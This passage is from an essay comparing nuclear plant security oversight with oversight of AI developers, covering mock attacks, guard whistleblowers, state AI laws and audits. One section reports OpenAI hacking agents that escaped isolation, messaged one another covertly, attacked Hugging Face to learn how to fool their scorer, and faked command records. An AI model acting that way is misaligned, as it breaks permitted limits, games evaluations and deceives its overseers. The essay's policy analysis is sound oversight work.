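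The changes give the public less reason to rely on the NRC's word, because more of the evidence will come from licensees, and the people who judge it have less time and less protection from political pressure. The changes will also make cleared reviewers less useful, because an auditor repeating the 2003 comparison a few years from now would find no recorded wins and losses and would have to reconstruct them from inspectors' notes. None of this proves that any plant has become easier to attack.

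Until 2028, Congress could ask GAO to attend both the NRC's own exercises and the ones that licensees run, and to publish a comparison.

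## Whistleblowers, guard surveys and leaks

Auditors visit a few plants every few years. Guards are at their plants every night and know who sleeps on duty, whose radio is broken and how often anyone practises shooting. Some of what the public knows about nuclear security comes from guards, or from engineers inside the NRC, who chose to disclose it. Whether this was legal depended on what they disclosed and to whom.

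### Who may tell what to whom

A guard at Alder Point who finds his colleagues asleep can report it to his employer or to the NRC. He can also write to a member of Congress, go to a journalist, or answer questions from an outside group interviewing guards at many plants.

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 protects nuclear workers who raise safety concerns. An employer may not dismiss or penalize a worker for reporting a suspected violation, refusing to take part in one, or testifying before Congress. A worker who thinks his employer has done so has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, which can order the employer to reinstate and compensate him. The section doesn't mention journalists or interviewers. A worker who spoke to them might try to rely on its catch-all clause, but it might not protect him.

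Nothing in section 211 permits anyone to disclose Safeguards Information, which limits what the guard can lawfully say:

| Route | If the message contains Safeguards Information | Protection against reprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the employer or the NRC | Lawful if the recipient may see it | Section 211 |
| Disclosure to Congress | Members can get it by asking for it for oversight; sending it unasked is less certain | Section 211 covers testimony |
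| Leak to the press | Unlawful, and a felony if wilful | Uncertain |
| Interview with an outside group | Unlawful, and a felony if wilful | Uncertain |

Guards can still talk to anyone about their pay and fatigue. They have to be more careful about naming a tower where guards sleep on duty, because the definition of Safeguards Information now includes uncorrected weaknesses. Guards may therefore be least free to complain publicly about the problems that most need attention.

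Winning a case under section 211 is also hard. In 2004, a contractor fired James Speegle, a foreman at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, after he complained about paint that could flake off and clog emergency pumps. When an appeals panel at the Labor Department ruled in his favour, EHS Today's *Department of Labor* called it a "rare victory" for a nuclear whistleblower.

### The guards POGO interviewed

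POGO had investigated security at nuclear weapons sites, and in early 2002 guards from commercial power plants began to contact it with similar worries. For *Nuclear Power Plant Security*, it interviewed more than 20 of them, from 13 plants with 24 reactors. It also talked to members of the Army and Navy special forces who run mock attacks, and to current and former NRC officials.

The guards were confident of defeating an attack at only one plant in four. More than half said their plants had responded to September 11 by making existing guards work longer, up to six 12-hour shifts in a row, instead of hiring more. Most of the guards interviewed said they spent two or three hours, once a year, requalifying with their weapons, though industry executives had claimed they spent 90 hours a year. At six sites, guards earned $1 to $4 an hour less than the janitors. Nearly all the guards were worried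 about the lack of guidance on when they could shoot.

POGO also published a figure for the design basis threat of the time, which it said was "reportedly" three attackers and one insider. The NRC tries to keep such figures secret, so a survey of guards' complaints can also reveal protected details.

The NRC took the complaints fairly seriously. Its chairman, Meserve (2003), wrote to Representative Nita Lowey that the agency had asked its regional offices to search their files and that they had found similar allegations at several plants. NRC staff also checked the hours guards had actually worked over eight weeks and proposed an order to limit those hours. The NRC was already asking Congress to give guards more legal protection when they use force.

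Meserve objected to POGO's claim that plants had failed almost half of the mock attacks before 2001. He wrote that the exercises "were not pass-fail exams" and were meant to find weaknesses. GAO later found that plants lost at least one mock attack in 36% of visits, which suggests that POGO's figure was somewhat high but not wildly wrong.

The interviews can't show how common any of these problems were. Twenty-odd guards at 13 plants is fewer than two per plant, so the assessment of a whole plant may have rested on one person. The guards had also come forward on their own, and a contented guard has little reason to call a watchdog group. POGO later raised the total to more than 150 guards at over 30 plants, which makes the sample larger but no more representative if the new guards also came forward on their own. The interviews were most useful as a list of things to check. For example, the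 NRC could check working hours against payroll records.

### Peach Bottom, 2007

Wackenhut supplied the guards at Exelon's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. One of them, Kerry Beal, first told a supervisor in February 2007 that colleagues were sleeping on duty, according to POGO's *Whistleblower Demands NRC Commission Conducts Investigation of Security Violations*.

In late March a former Wackenhut security manager wrote to the NRC's inspectors at the plant on behalf of guards who he said were afraid to come forward. He wrote that guards worn out by overtime and 12-hour shifts were napping for ten minutes or more, and that others woke them to answer radio checks. He suggested hidden cameras, including in the "staging area" or ready room, where guards wait between patrols. He asked the NRC not to contact him or tell either company about the letter.

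The NRC Office of the Inspector General later found that staff at the agency's regional office had looked up three earlier complaints about Peach Bottom's guards, none of them substantiated, and decided that the new one was not an immediate safety issue. One engineer thought the letter contradicted itself because it said both that guards had seen others asleep in the towers and that the sleepers were out of sight. Nobody asked the manager to explain. He told the Inspector General's investigators that if the NRC had called him anyway, he would have named witnesses.

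On April 30 the regional office passed the complaint to Exelon. NRC policy encouraged staff to refer complaints to licensees, but not complaints against a licensee's management, and two of the three concerns were of that kind. The referral left out the trick with the radio checks and the suggestion about the ready room. NRC security inspectors began a weeklong inspection at Peach Bottom the same day, but the agency did not have them look into the complaint.

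Two Exelon investigators interviewed five managers and nine guards. They did not visit the ready room or interview anyone from the shift whose guards had been sleeping, because that shift was off duty when they came. On May 30 Exelon reported that it could not substantiate the complaint. An NRC inspector doubted that supervisors could surprise a guard in a tower. The inspector telephoned the plant once to ask about radio checks and was satisfied. The NRC closed the file on August 22.

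Nineteen days later, a reporter from WCBS, a New York television station, called and said he had a video of inattentive guards at Peach Bottom. He refused to give details. The regional staff had complained about the lack of details in the manager's letter, but they met on the day of the reporter's call and called the allegation a potentially significant safety issue.

Beal had recorded the video on four occasions between March and August. It showed ten guards, all from one team. Supervisors couldn't walk in on them because the ready room was locked, and a filing cabinet blocked the view from outside.

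The response to the video shows how little the usual methods would have found. After the reporter's call, the NRC's inspectors at the plant made extra checks at night and caught nobody. Guards from the team told NRC investigators that they knew of no inattentive colleagues, although the video had already been recorded. CBS News thought the NRC and both companies would probably have dismissed the claims without the video, which seems right.

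### What happened to everyone

Exelon ended its contract with Wackenhut and eventually put its own guards in all ten of its nuclear plants, but it did not keep Beal. The Washington Examiner's *Peach Bottom whistle-blower fired* (2007) reported the company's explanation that he "did not meet the selection criteria" for the new force. His lawyers asked the NRC to investigate retaliation. A worker who sues under section 211 has to show that his reports contributed to the decision, and a company choosing a whole new staff can usually offer other reasons.

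The NRC proposed to fine Exelon $65,000 and gave it credit for correcting the problem quickly. World Nuclear News' *NRC responds to plant security violations* reported that the NRC had proposed twice as much, $130,000, over sleeping Wackenhut guards at Turkey Point in Florida. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported that in 1988 the agency proposed a record $1.25 million fine at Peach Bottom itself, under an earlier owner, in a case involving reactor operators.

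Peter Stockton of POGO calculated that the maximum penalty, charged for every day from the March letter to the September video, would have been about $23 million. *Peter Stockton's Comments to NRC's Regulatory Information Conference* compares the actual fine of $65,000 with Exelon's yearly profit of $2.7 billion. The maximum would have been harsh for naps in a waiting room, but the actual fine was too small for a company that size to notice. The guard company's loss of its contract at ten plants probably did more than the fine to alarm other guard companies.

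Two reviews of the NRC's conduct reached different conclusions. The agency's internal review, *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008), found that staff had followed the rules on two of the three concerns and that doing more was unlikely to have exposed the sleeping any earlier. The Inspector General was harsher and listed four things the regional office could have done: call the manager, give Exelon the details, alert the inspectors who worked at the plant, and use the inspection already under way. None would have taken much effort. In December 2007, the case also led the NRC to question every reactor licensee about attentiveness.

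### How common was it?

The video proved that ten guards at Peach Bottom had been inattentive, and NRC investigators confirmed it, but it did not show how many guards slept at other plants. The NRC had also found guards asleep at Turkey Point between 2004 and 2006, some with colleagues acting as lookouts, and its inspectors came across inattentive guards at Indian Point and Beaver Valley in 2007. Exelon reviewed its other plants after the video and found no problems, but its investigators had also found none at Peach Bottom.

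The number of leaks is a poor measure of security lapses because it also depends on how likely each lapse is to come out. Two lapses that each have a 50% chance of leaking would produce one leak on average, and so would 20 lapses that each have a 5% chance. In the second case, there would be no leaks about 36% of the time (0.95^20), so an absence of leaks would be weak evidence of good security. If other guards noticed what happened to Beal, the chance of a leak may have fallen, and leaks could then become rarer even if guards slept just as much.

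A random, anonymous survey of guards would do better. If 400 randomly chosen guards honestly reported whether they had seen a colleague asleep on duty in the past year, the result would be accurate to within about five percentage points. Honest answers would be hard to get, given what the Peach Bottom guards told federal investigators, but anonymity would give guards less reason to protect themselves. The NRC could publish the national percentage without naming any plant.

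### Oconee and the dam upstream

The best-known dispute inside the NRC about secrecy concerned the risk of flooding at the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina. The plant has three reactors and is 11 miles downriver from the Jocassee Dam, an earth dam whose failure could flood the plant.

In 2010 the NRC put Richard Perkins, one of its engineers, in charge of a study of dam failures upstream of nuclear plants, and it redacted parts of the result. In September 2012 Perkins complained to the Inspector General, in *Flooding Nuclear Power Plants Close to Dams* (Perkins, 2012), that the NRC had "intentionally mischaracterized" safety information as security information to conceal it. Days later Lawrence Criscione, a risk engineer at the agency, wrote to its chair in support. He also wanted Congress's oversight committees to know, and he thought the NRC was taking too long to deal with the danger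 at Oconee.

The NRC's spokesman would not discuss the complaint but said the agency had coordinated the redactions with the Department of Homeland Security, FERC and the Army Corps of Engineers, according to HuffPost's *Flood Threat To Nuclear Plants Covered Up By Regulators, NRC Whistleblower Claims*. In 2013 the NRC withheld part of a paper on Jocassee under Exemption 7 of the Freedom of Information Act, which a court had already accepted as grounds for withholding the Hoover and Glen Canyon flood maps. The NRC's position was defensible, since dams are also potential targets for attack.

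But Criscione told HuffPost that if the NRC believed there was a security weakness, it should do something about it and "not merely withhold it from public discussion." Secrecy may make sabotage a little less likely, but it does not stop a dam from failing because of heavy rain or a badly built embankment, and it removes the public pressure that might get a flood wall built. Duke Energy, which runs Oconee, told HuffPost that the plant was safe and that the company was still looking at better flood protection. Criscione called the assurances about flooding double-speak, because the regulations did not include a failure of the dam among the floods a plant had to withstand.

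The same label covered disagreement among the NRC's staff. One employee formally objected to a draft letter accepting Duke's flood analysis, arguing that Duke had not assumed the worst possible reservoir levels. The NRC form recording the objection is marked "Official Use Only" and security-related.

PEER, a group that supports government employees who raise environmental concerns, sued for the records. It said that all three agencies the NRC had consulted had agreed to their release. That appears to conflict with the spokesman's account, unless the agencies changed their minds or the two sides meant different documents. The NRC later gave PEER some of the records, including Criscione's letter.

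Criscione accused the Inspector General's office of retaliating against him for writing to Congress. The Office of Special Counsel (OSC), which handles such complaints from federal employees, announced a settlement in the case. The Inspector General's office denied wrongdoing but paid him $15,000 for damages and legal fees. The settlement did not decide whether the label on the flood information was justified. The case does show a weakness in the internal route, because the office he accused is the one that is supposed to receive complaints about the NRC.

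### The Energy Department's unpublished orders

The leaks and disputes at Peach Bottom and Oconee concerned facts about particular plants, whereas in January 2026 the rules themselves were secret. Brumfiel (2026) reported for National Public Radio (NPR), in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, that the Department of Energy had rewritten its safety and security requirements for a new group of experimental reactors and shown them to the companies building those reactors, but not to the public.

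President Trump had ordered the department to get at least three such reactors running by July 4, 2026. The reactors are commercial designs, and some are outside the government's own laboratories, but the department, not the NRC, approves them. The department sets its requirements in "orders", which it can lawfully change without asking for public comment. In the past it posted these orders in a public database.

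NPR obtained more than a dozen of the new orders, which were about 750 pages shorter than the old ones, a cut of roughly two-thirds. A single 23-page order replaced seven security directives that had totaled over 500 pages. The new orders dropped detailed requirements for firearms training and emergency drills, as well as limits on how many hours a guard could work in a day or week. Guards had complained to POGO about long hours in 2002.

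Ten companies had seen the orders before the public knew they existed. The department said it had shared early copies as part of an "iterative effort" to speed up its reviews while maintaining standards. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reported that the copies NPR had seen in January were marked "Approved", not as drafts. The department posted the orders on a website and told NPR so in February, in reply to a request under the Freedom of Information Act. Its spokesperson said it had posted them "earlier this year".

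Critics objected to the content as well as the secrecy. Lyman (2026) argued in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* that vague standards would leave too much to the companies, and that the weaker rules could spread to ordinary power plants because the NRC had agreed to limit its later reviews of these designs. Christopher Hanson, the former NRC chairman whom Trump had dismissed, doubted that shorter rules would save time, since companies could no longer look up how to comply. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office until 2024, agreed that one of the deleted radiation rules was worth reconsidering. But she said if the department could share the orders with companies, there was "a really important question as to why it's not public."

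There was no apparent security reason for the delay. The department published the orders within weeks of the report, and the old versions had been public for years without anyone treating them as a help to saboteurs. Agencies often keep drafts private, and reasonably so, but these rules were already approved and in use. Until someone leaked them, they were close to a deep secret, like the hidden labelling policy that covered up the Nuclear Fuel Services spill. In this case the leak proved nearly everything that mattered, because there is only one set of rules and so no question of how typical it is.

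### Faster answers for dissenting staff

NRC employees who disagree with a decision have two formal ways to object. They can file a "nonconcurrence" while the agency is still working on it, as the employee did over Oconee, or a "differing professional opinion" once the agency has settled its position. Staff use the two procedures at most about ten times a year.

In March 2026 the NRC shortened both, as reported in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026):

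| Procedure | Before | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Nonconcurrence | 59 business days | 11 to 15 |
| Differing professional opinion | 135 business days, not always met | 11 to 21 |

The NRC uses a new screening tool to rank each objection by its importance for safety, and gives more effort to those that rank higher. It will not review an issue again if it has already dealt with it. Employees who handle an objection are to work on nothing else until they finish. Michael King, the head of the agency's staff, said that many objections were "not all that safety significant" and that the NRC did not want to spend years on them. Congress had asked for something similar in the 2024 ADVANCE Act, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had recommended quicker decisions and ways to settle disputes without escalating them.

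A quick answer also helps the dissenter, because an objection that takes a year to resolve may come too late to change anything. Two trial cases took an average of seven and a half days, but two trials can't show whether that is enough time for a dispute about something like the height of a flood.

Peach Bottom illustrates a risk of the screening. Staff there ranked the manager's letter as not urgent, partly because the NRC had already looked into similar complaints and substantiated none. Both judgments were wrong, and a procedure that begins by ranking objections and setting aside repeats could lead to the same mistake more quickly. Much will depend on whether someone other than the manager whose decision is being challenged does the ranking.

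Staff who lose faith in the internal procedures can still go to the Inspector General, to Congress or to the press. CNN's account of the proposed cut in inspection hours came from an internal document, and Nilsen quoted an unnamed NRC employee who said inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find." The Inspector General may soon have less time for such complaints. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that the White House budget for 2027 would cut that office's funds by 24.2%, three times the cut for the NRC as a whole.

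## Checking AI developers' security without publishing it

Companies that build advanced AI models also have defences to keep secret, and a developer that published a map of its computer network would help attackers break in. Outsiders still want to know whether the defences work. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers to disclose some information about how they manage risk. In August 2026, three outside investigators published an account of a serious failure at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

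### What developers have to protect

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Someone who copies them can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor it. The developer can't disable a stolen copy the way it can cancel a stolen password.

Training methods are also worth stealing, and they are harder to protect than model weights. A RAND report on protecting these methods notes that a company can keep its weights in one secure place, but know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. Developers also have to protect internal systems such as software repositories and test environments, because an intruder could use them to reach the weights or attack someone else.

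In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, in *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined five security levels according to the attackers that a developer's defences should stop. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company that one of the authors runs, says that they identified 38 distinct ways to attack. Roughly, the levels are:

| Level | Attackers the defences should mostly stop |
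|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Each level is a little like a design basis threat, except that its assumptions about attackers are public. The levels also cover stronger attackers. A nuclear plant does not have to be able to defeat a foreign military, but a developer aiming for level 5 is trying to keep out a foreign state that badly wants its model.

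Apart from the risk of theft, a model can do damage through its own unauthorised actions. Developers increasingly run models as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent might break into another company's computers even though nobody stole the model or told it to do so. Protection against theft doesn't prevent this, so the developer also needs ways to confine its agents and monitor what they do. The two problems overlap when an agent obtains passwords, because it can then do much of what a dishonest employee could.

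### American state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks if it trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, but the law does not say how strong the protection has to be. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a developer breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about it, which gives a cautious developer some reason to promise little.

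The developer can black out parts of what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The law doesn't require it to send the original to anyone, whereas a nuclear licensee has to show the NRC its whole security plan. California's emergency services office does receive confidential summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months.

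Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. But unauthorized copying of weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and nobody was hurt, the developer would apparently not have to report the theft under that clause.

New York nearly went further with its RAISE Act. As Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, the act called for a yearly independent audit and gave state officials access to unredacted safety plans, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul thought the bill was not specific enough and had already agreed on changes with the legislature, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).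 She signed the amended act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended act does not require audits, according to *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the law firm Cooley. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the act.

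Illinois does require audits under SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which its governor signed in July 2026. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer may make it read them on site and forbid it to take notes.

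In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain what the auditor examined and how. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state. The statute entitles the state only to that copy, though Cooley says simply that the state gets the audit report. State officials may therefore know no more about a developer's weak points than anyone else who reads the redacted copy.

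Cooley also warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators". The NRC worries about giving attackers a road map, which is a better reason for secrecy. Since Illinois lets developers do the redacting themselves, and allows them to redact trade secrets, readers will have trouble telling whether a redaction is meant to keep information from attackers or from regulators.

The audit also tests the developer against a framework that the developer wrote, as if Alder Point's licensee had chosen how many attackers its guards must defeat and then hired someone to confirm that they could. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a federal law should let agencies set minimum standards and hold companies to them. That would fix this problem, although the nuclear industry's influence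 on the 2003 design basis threat suggests that an agency may also set the standard that companies want.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives people time to build the auditing expertise the law will need.

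### What the European Commission can demand

European regulators have much stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, get access to the models and order corrections, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A separate code of practice explains the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce risks and makes it easier for developers to comply, according to the European Commission (2026).

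*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the evaluators do. It may also appoint outside experts, whom the developer can object to but not veto. When the Commission judges the experts' independence, it must consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months.

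The Commission's experts could get even better access to a developer than GAO's auditors had to the NRC. But the regulation is about evaluating models, and it does not tell the Commission to stage mock attacks on a developer's defences.

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes requests to selected developers of the most advanced models, so it is unclear whether all the companies had to answer the questions about security. The Commission did not name the recipients. It skipped some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

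The public knows that the questions exist but not who received them or how the recipients answered. Its confidence depends on the Commission's ability to judge the answers, and the Commission's staff is small. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people in the office work on AI safety.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them discovered they could leave one another messages in a store of software packages they all used. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how OpenAI's scoring program worked,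 so they could fool it.

These findings come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let them work at its offices for six days. It did not pay them, but it gave them free model usage that they valued at about $400,000.

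OpenAI gave the investigators more access over time. At first it showed them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators wrote up their results and noted what was missing, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 of the messages and files the agents exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

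They then checked whether they were seeing only a selection of the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for each sender in the transcripts they had. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. Other reviewers with secret access could use the same method. An auditor at Alder Point, for example, could pick random dates from the guards' payroll and ask for the inspection records from those days.

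OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove anything else that was not already public. Their private report had over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited them to 30 in the published version, so they paraphrased others. It also removed some figures and some background on how it had trained one of the models. The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

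The narrow scope hides more than these redactions do. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. They left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, whether the planned repairs were adequate, and what happened after July 13, when agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems.

An outsider would ask those questions about security, and the report's timeline makes them more pressing. Agents gained administrator access to the software store on June 26. OpenAI began a security investigation on July 5, after their activity caused an outage, and switched to a fresh copy of the store the next day. It approved new experiments on July 7, and by the following afternoon agents were using the new store to send messages again. A reader can see that the fix did not stop the messages, but cannot tell whether OpenAI should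 have known it would fail.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the transcripts were so long that they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model used by about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The fakes they found were small tests and easy to spot.

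The investigators also admit that METR depends on good relations with developers. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Of the five conditions for trusting a cleared reviewer, competence was the one they met best. They could not make OpenAI respond, and OpenAI decided what access they had.

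A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that US law gives the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. METR wants later investigations to cover root causes and whether the developer's countermeasures would work. It accepts that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

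A developer could also let evaluators work inside the company permanently, as the NRC does with its inspectors at each plant. They would see ordinary days as well as the incidents the developer chooses to show them. But the inspectors at Peach Bottom never caught the sleeping guards, and an evaluator who hopes to stay at the company has more reason than a visitor to keep its goodwill.

### How the nuclear arrangements would carry over

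Each of the main nuclear arrangements has a rough counterpart in AI. The AI laws were not obviously modelled on the NRC's rules, so the matches below are inferences from how the rules work.

| Nuclear arrangement | Nearest AI equivalent | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Public standard with secret details | The developer's published framework | The developer sets its own standard |
| National totals from mock attacks | Yearly state totals of safety incidents | They count incidents, not tests |
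| Auditor with secret access | Illinois audits, experts appointed by the Commission | In Illinois the developer picks and pays the auditor |
| Closed hearing | Restricted access to the Commission's files | Only the developer's side gets in |
| Protected whistleblower | California's rules for certain employees | No protection for talking to the press |

State incident totals will be a poor substitute for test results. California is due to publish anonymous, combined information about incidents every year from 2027, and Illinois from 2029. Thefts of model weights count only if somebody is hurt or killed, so the total could be zero even after several successful thefts.

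When the European Commission is preparing to fine an AI developer, a few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's documents in full. They must not work for the developer and can't tell it what they read. Mothers for Peace asked the NRC for something similar when it wanted its lawyer and expert to see secret studies of Diablo Canyon, and the NRC refused. European officials evidently think this kind of access is workable, but it exists to let an accused company defend itself. In the American states, someone who doubts a developer's claims has no licensing hearing to join and can't sue under the state laws, because, as MultiState points out, only the attorney general can enforce them.

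California protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can look into the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give employees who use it monthly updates. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to his dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. Kerry Beal, who filmed the guards at Peach Bottom, worked for a contractor. A night guard in a similar position, at a data centre that a cloud company runs for an AI developer, would probably not be covered by these rules, although California's general whistleblower law might still help him.

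### Remote attacks, repeated attempts and quick repairs

Unlike people who storm a reactor, hackers can keep trying. Suppose that each attempt to steal a developer's weights has a 1% chance of success. One attempt will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

This makes tests harder to interpret. An auditor who fails 300 times in 300 attempts can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1% per attempt. But an attacker with a 1% success rate and 300 attempts would almost certainly get in. The auditor would need about 8,500 failures in a row to show, with the same confidence, that an attacker with 300 attempts has at most a 10% chance of getting in.

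Software can at least be tested thousands of times, which isn't possible with mock attacks using laser guns. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for its hacking experiments. The calculation is still too simple, because real attackers learn from their failures, and an automated test that repeats known tricks is weak evidence about new ones.

In Swire's model, secrecy is less valuable when attackers can try repeatedly. Quick repairs also reduce the need for secrecy, because a developer can often fix a software weakness and publish an account of it within weeks of finding it. Both points favour more openness about AI developers' security than about a nuclear plant's, though some weaknesses, such as flaws in a data centre's design, take much longer to fix.

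A capable foreign state may already know much of what a developer withholds, through spies or intercepted messages, in which case secrecy mostly keeps the information from the public. But such a state can also patiently combine small disclosures that would be useless to an ordinary criminal. The case for secrecy is therefore weakest for facts that a state could easily learn and strongest for current details that it would need an insider to get.

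Theft is also harder to notice than sabotage. Everyone would know if attackers destroyed a reactor's cooling system, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place. Years without a reported theft are therefore even weaker evidence of good security than years without an attack on a reactor.

The largest gap is that neither California nor Illinois requires a regulator to test developers' defences the way the NRC has tested plants. The NRC's exercises have many faults, but someone other than the licensee wrote the scenarios and recorded who won. An Illinois auditor could comply with the law by reading documents and interviewing managers without trying to break in.

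### A one-page audit statement

A public statement could fill part of this gap without helping attackers much. Suppose that an auditor has examined Larkfield, an invented AI developer, and publishes this:

> Larkfield aims to stop criminal groups and its own employees from copying its unreleased model weights (RAND security level 3). It does not claim to stop a foreign intelligence service. We have no financial interest in Larkfield, which chose us and paid a fixed fee. Five of our staff spent 20 days on site in March 2028. They decided which systems to examine and saw everything they asked for except two contracts with a cloud supplier. We tried 40 times to copy a dummy file that Larkfield had protected in the same way as its weights. All 20 attempts from outside the network failed, but two of the 20 from an ordinary employee's account succeeded. Larkfield closed both routes within nine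 days, and the same attacks then failed. Larkfield followed its published framework, except that it twice missed its quarterly check of who has access to the weights. We did not examine whether Larkfield's AI agents could act without authorisation. Larkfield removed 14 pages from the public version of our full report, 12 because they describe current defences and two to protect trade secrets. Nothing it removed would change these conclusions.

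The statement omits which systems the auditor attacked, how the two successful attacks worked, and where Larkfield keeps its weights. A thief would learn from it that an employee's account is a better starting point than the open internet, but could have guessed that without it.

An outsider could judge whether level 3 is high enough, because it is defined by the attackers Larkfield has in mind. If she thinks foreign governments want this model, she can object that the level is too low. The neighbour at Alder Point can't make the equivalent argument about the NRC's standard because she doesn't know the number.

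The statement gives her fairly good evidence, though not proof, that Larkfield meets the standard. Forty attempts are few, and the missed checks concern the employees who pose the greater risk. The quick repairs are reassuring only about those two routes.

The reader learns least about whether the auditor is honest. She knows who chose and paid the auditor, what it could not see, and that it reported some bad news, but not whether it ever fails a developer. The auditor could also state how many developers it has examined and how many it found inadequate, which would help her judge how willing it is to report failures.

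Illinois will require some of these details, including the auditor's methods, conflicts of interest and findings of non-compliance. It will not require mock attacks or a named security level. The law requires the developer to publish the summary but does not say that the auditor must approve the wording. Requiring the auditor to write and sign the summary would cost very little.

A reasonable objection to naming the level is that a foreign intelligence service choosing between two developers might target the one that admits it can't keep a state out. Silence could also reveal that a developer is weak, as it could for a nuclear plant. But a state with good spies can probably find the weaker company without help, and the admission would also reach the customers and legislators who could press for better defences.

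### Technical proofs

Some checks rely partly on mathematics or hardware, so they do not require trusting a reviewer's word. The simplest uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Larkfield's auditor could publish the fingerprint of the full report on the day it was finished. A court, or anyone else who later obtained the report, could then recalculate the fingerprint to check whether anyone had changed the text. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the report's contents, provided that the auditor first adds some random text to the report so that nobody can test guesses against the fingerprint.

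Some computer chips can sign a record of the software that a machine has loaded. A regulator could use such records to check that the servers holding a model's weights run an approved program, without receiving the weights. A more ambitious method, the zero-knowledge proof, lets someone show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A developer might use one to prove that everyone in its access log is on an approved list.

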